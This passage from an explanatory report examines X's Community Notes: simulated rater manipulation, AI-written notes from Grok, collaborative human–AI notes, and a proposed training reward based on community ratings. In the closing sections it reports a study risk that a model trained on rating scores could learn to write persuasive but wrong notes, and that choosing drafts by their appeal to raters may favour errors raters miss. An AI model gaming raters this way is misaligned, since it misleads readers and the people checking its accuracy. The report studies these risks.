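The Los Angeles mayoral election provides an example of the second group. An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote counts, and presented the changing numbers as evidence that the count was rigged against candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) recounts that people and AI systems both submitted notes, but none passed. A rule that requires agreement across viewpoints is least able to correct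 claims that one side is committed to, and those may be the claims that most need correcting.

Agreement across viewpoints doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because both sides could find a false note convincing. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, so passing the threshold seems to be good evidence of accuracy, at least on that subject. However, the threshold probably also keeps out many accurate notes.

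### Suppressing good notes

Nobody knows the true quality of 1.85 million notes, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters with qualities they set, then ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across notes much as they are on X.

Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm hid more than 40% of the helpful notes under most conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful. In a separate test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The notes in that test were also less varied, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the problem probably comes from having too few ratings to separate a note's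 quality from the effect of who rated it.

Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters, who marked good notes as unhelpful. When these raters targeted notes with one slant, they began to have an effect once they made up about 5% of all raters, and at about 20% they suppressed every helpful note with that slant. Notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. Where honest raters were already polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes, dishonest raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters. When dishonest raters targeted all good notes regardless of slant, without coordinating, the system failed completely once they reached about 12%.

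X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, it worked well when there were few dishonest raters. Once there were enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings matched the verdicts and the filter stopped removing them. Any check that compares raters with the consensus has this weakness, including the ones developers use on paid raters.

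The percentages refer to all raters in the simulation, not just those who rate a particular note. If they carried over to the 1.15 million raters in X's data, 5% would mean nearly 58,000 people. Disrupting a smaller platform would take fewer people. Like the algorithm, the simulation assumes that viewpoints differ along only one dimension. Nobody knows how many real raters behave like the simulation's dishonest ones, so it is better evidence of how the rule could fail than of how often it does.

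### Lifting weak notes

A bad note should be harder to force through under a bridging rule than under a simple count, because an outsider needs apparent support from both sides as well as enough votes. Selvam and colleagues tested this by simulating coordinated ratings on recent notes from X's data. They found that up to 10.7% of the notes scoring below the median could have reached the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

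| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The notes closest to the threshold were the most exposed, while those that people had clearly rejected were safe. Some of the exposed notes may have been good but lacked ratings, so lifting them would not always do harm. Selvam and colleagues also prove that an unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which can't happen under a k-of-n rule.

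The figures cover only the core formula. X adds several defences to it:

- It looks for groups of accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line.
- It compares the overall score with one based only on ratings that X asked people to give, and hides the note if the two differ too much.

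X introduced the last of these as a result of the study. It restores some of the random assignment that protects a paid panel from strategic labelling, because an outsider can't choose whom X asks. If X asked one eligible rater in a hundred about each note, an outsider would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

These defences have a drawback that the study mentions only briefly. All but the first can only keep a note hidden, so they reduce false acceptances but don't help a note that dishonest raters have voted down. The system's larger problem seems to be good notes that never appear.

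Several of the researchers work for X. They measured resistance to manipulation rather than actual manipulation. They also held all other ratings fixed, but in practice a bad note under a popular post soon attracts honest raters who can remove it. On the other hand, their search for the most effective ratings was approximate, so the true number needed could be lower.

### Notes written by AI

Outside developers can run AI writers on Community Notes, and X runs its own, called Community Writer. DiResta's *Briefing* reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all the notes that raters found helpful in September 2026. X built the system so that users rather than the company would decide what counts as misleading, but its software now proposes most of the notes that users approve.

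Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independently tested AI-written notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, by about ten percentage points in the centre. Yet X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

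Much of this is because the algorithm pulls a note's score toward the default when the note has few ratings. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. In the worked example, if 85% of a balanced group approve, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and passes, while one with 22 ratings scores 0.35 and stays hidden. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored higher than human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

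X's AI writer is designed to produce notes that pass the threshold. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. Two versions of X's language model Grok then draft up to three notes each, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After as few as three ratings, another model can delete a note that seems likely to fail. In June the writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown.

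This saves raters' time. Notes from X's writer used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of the notes shown. But predicting success also means avoiding posts on which people probably won't agree. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the first model discarded about a quarter of those on which a human note eventually succeeded. Some divisive posts probably never get an AI note for the same reason.

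Choosing one draft in 66 by its appeal to raters is also a form of optimisation, even if nobody trains the model on the result. It may therefore favour errors that raters miss, as training did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Miller and colleagues judge the AI writer by its ratings, so their results can't show whether this happens. Experts could check by auditing a few hundred published AI notes.

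### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. One well-informed person can change the result, as in the discussions among graders described earlier.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written in the first three months. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, so the suggestions helped. Scores rose most when a revision responded to a challenge to the note's main claim, an opinion about whether the post needed a note, or an editing suggestion. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of comments that expressed a moral or personal judgement, so raters changed the facts in a note far more than its values.

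Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main reason seems to be that collaborative notes got too few ratings. X treats each revision as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version. In the worked example, a note with five average raters would score at most 0.22, even if the raters came from both sides and all approved.

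The raters were also more polarised than those of other notes, which makes agreement harder to reach. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other note, so these may have been harder or less visible cases. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how the other raters would have changed their ratings. A note could then be improved without having to collect all its ratings again.

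### Community ratings as a training reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training models on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a note. The developer would calculate the note's expected score from those predictions and use it as the reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear.

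This would reward different answers than ordinary preference training does. Suppose 70% of raters are on one side and 30% on the other, and they judge two answers. The first wins approval from 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, or 66% of all raters. The second wins approval from 62% of each side. A reward based on the share of votes favours the first answer. Without penalties, the bridging score depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates, which is 50% for the first answer and 62% for the second, so it favours the second.

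The larger side loses its advantage only along the viewpoint scale that the algorithm has learned. A minority that doesn't correspond to one end of that scale, such as the few people who recognise a particular insult, would get no extra weight. A bridging reward also wouldn't correct a fault that both sides like, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Li and colleagues identify related risks. A model trained for high scores could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes and to assemble convincing evidence for them. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted scores, which might make the notes less bland but not more accurate.

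The nearest known example of reinforcement learning with a note's score as the reward is CN Grok, one of the two models in X's Community Writer. CN Grok is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe the method only as post-training, so the model may have learned by imitating successful notes instead. X also trained one of the models that reject drafts to predict whether a note would succeed. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that Keith Coleman, X's head of Community Notes, spoke of "continuous learning from community feedback" when X launched collaborative notes. He was describing what the feature made possible, not a model X had already trained.

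Other AI companies can't easily try the method on the same data, because X forbids using its programming interface or content to train foundation or frontier models. X could test whether the training worked, because its writer was allowed to submit a note from the ordinary Grok model alongside the one from CN Grok on a random 10% of posts. Comparing the two sets' scores would show whether the training made notes more acceptable across viewpoints. Experts could also check the same notes to see whether it made them more accurate.
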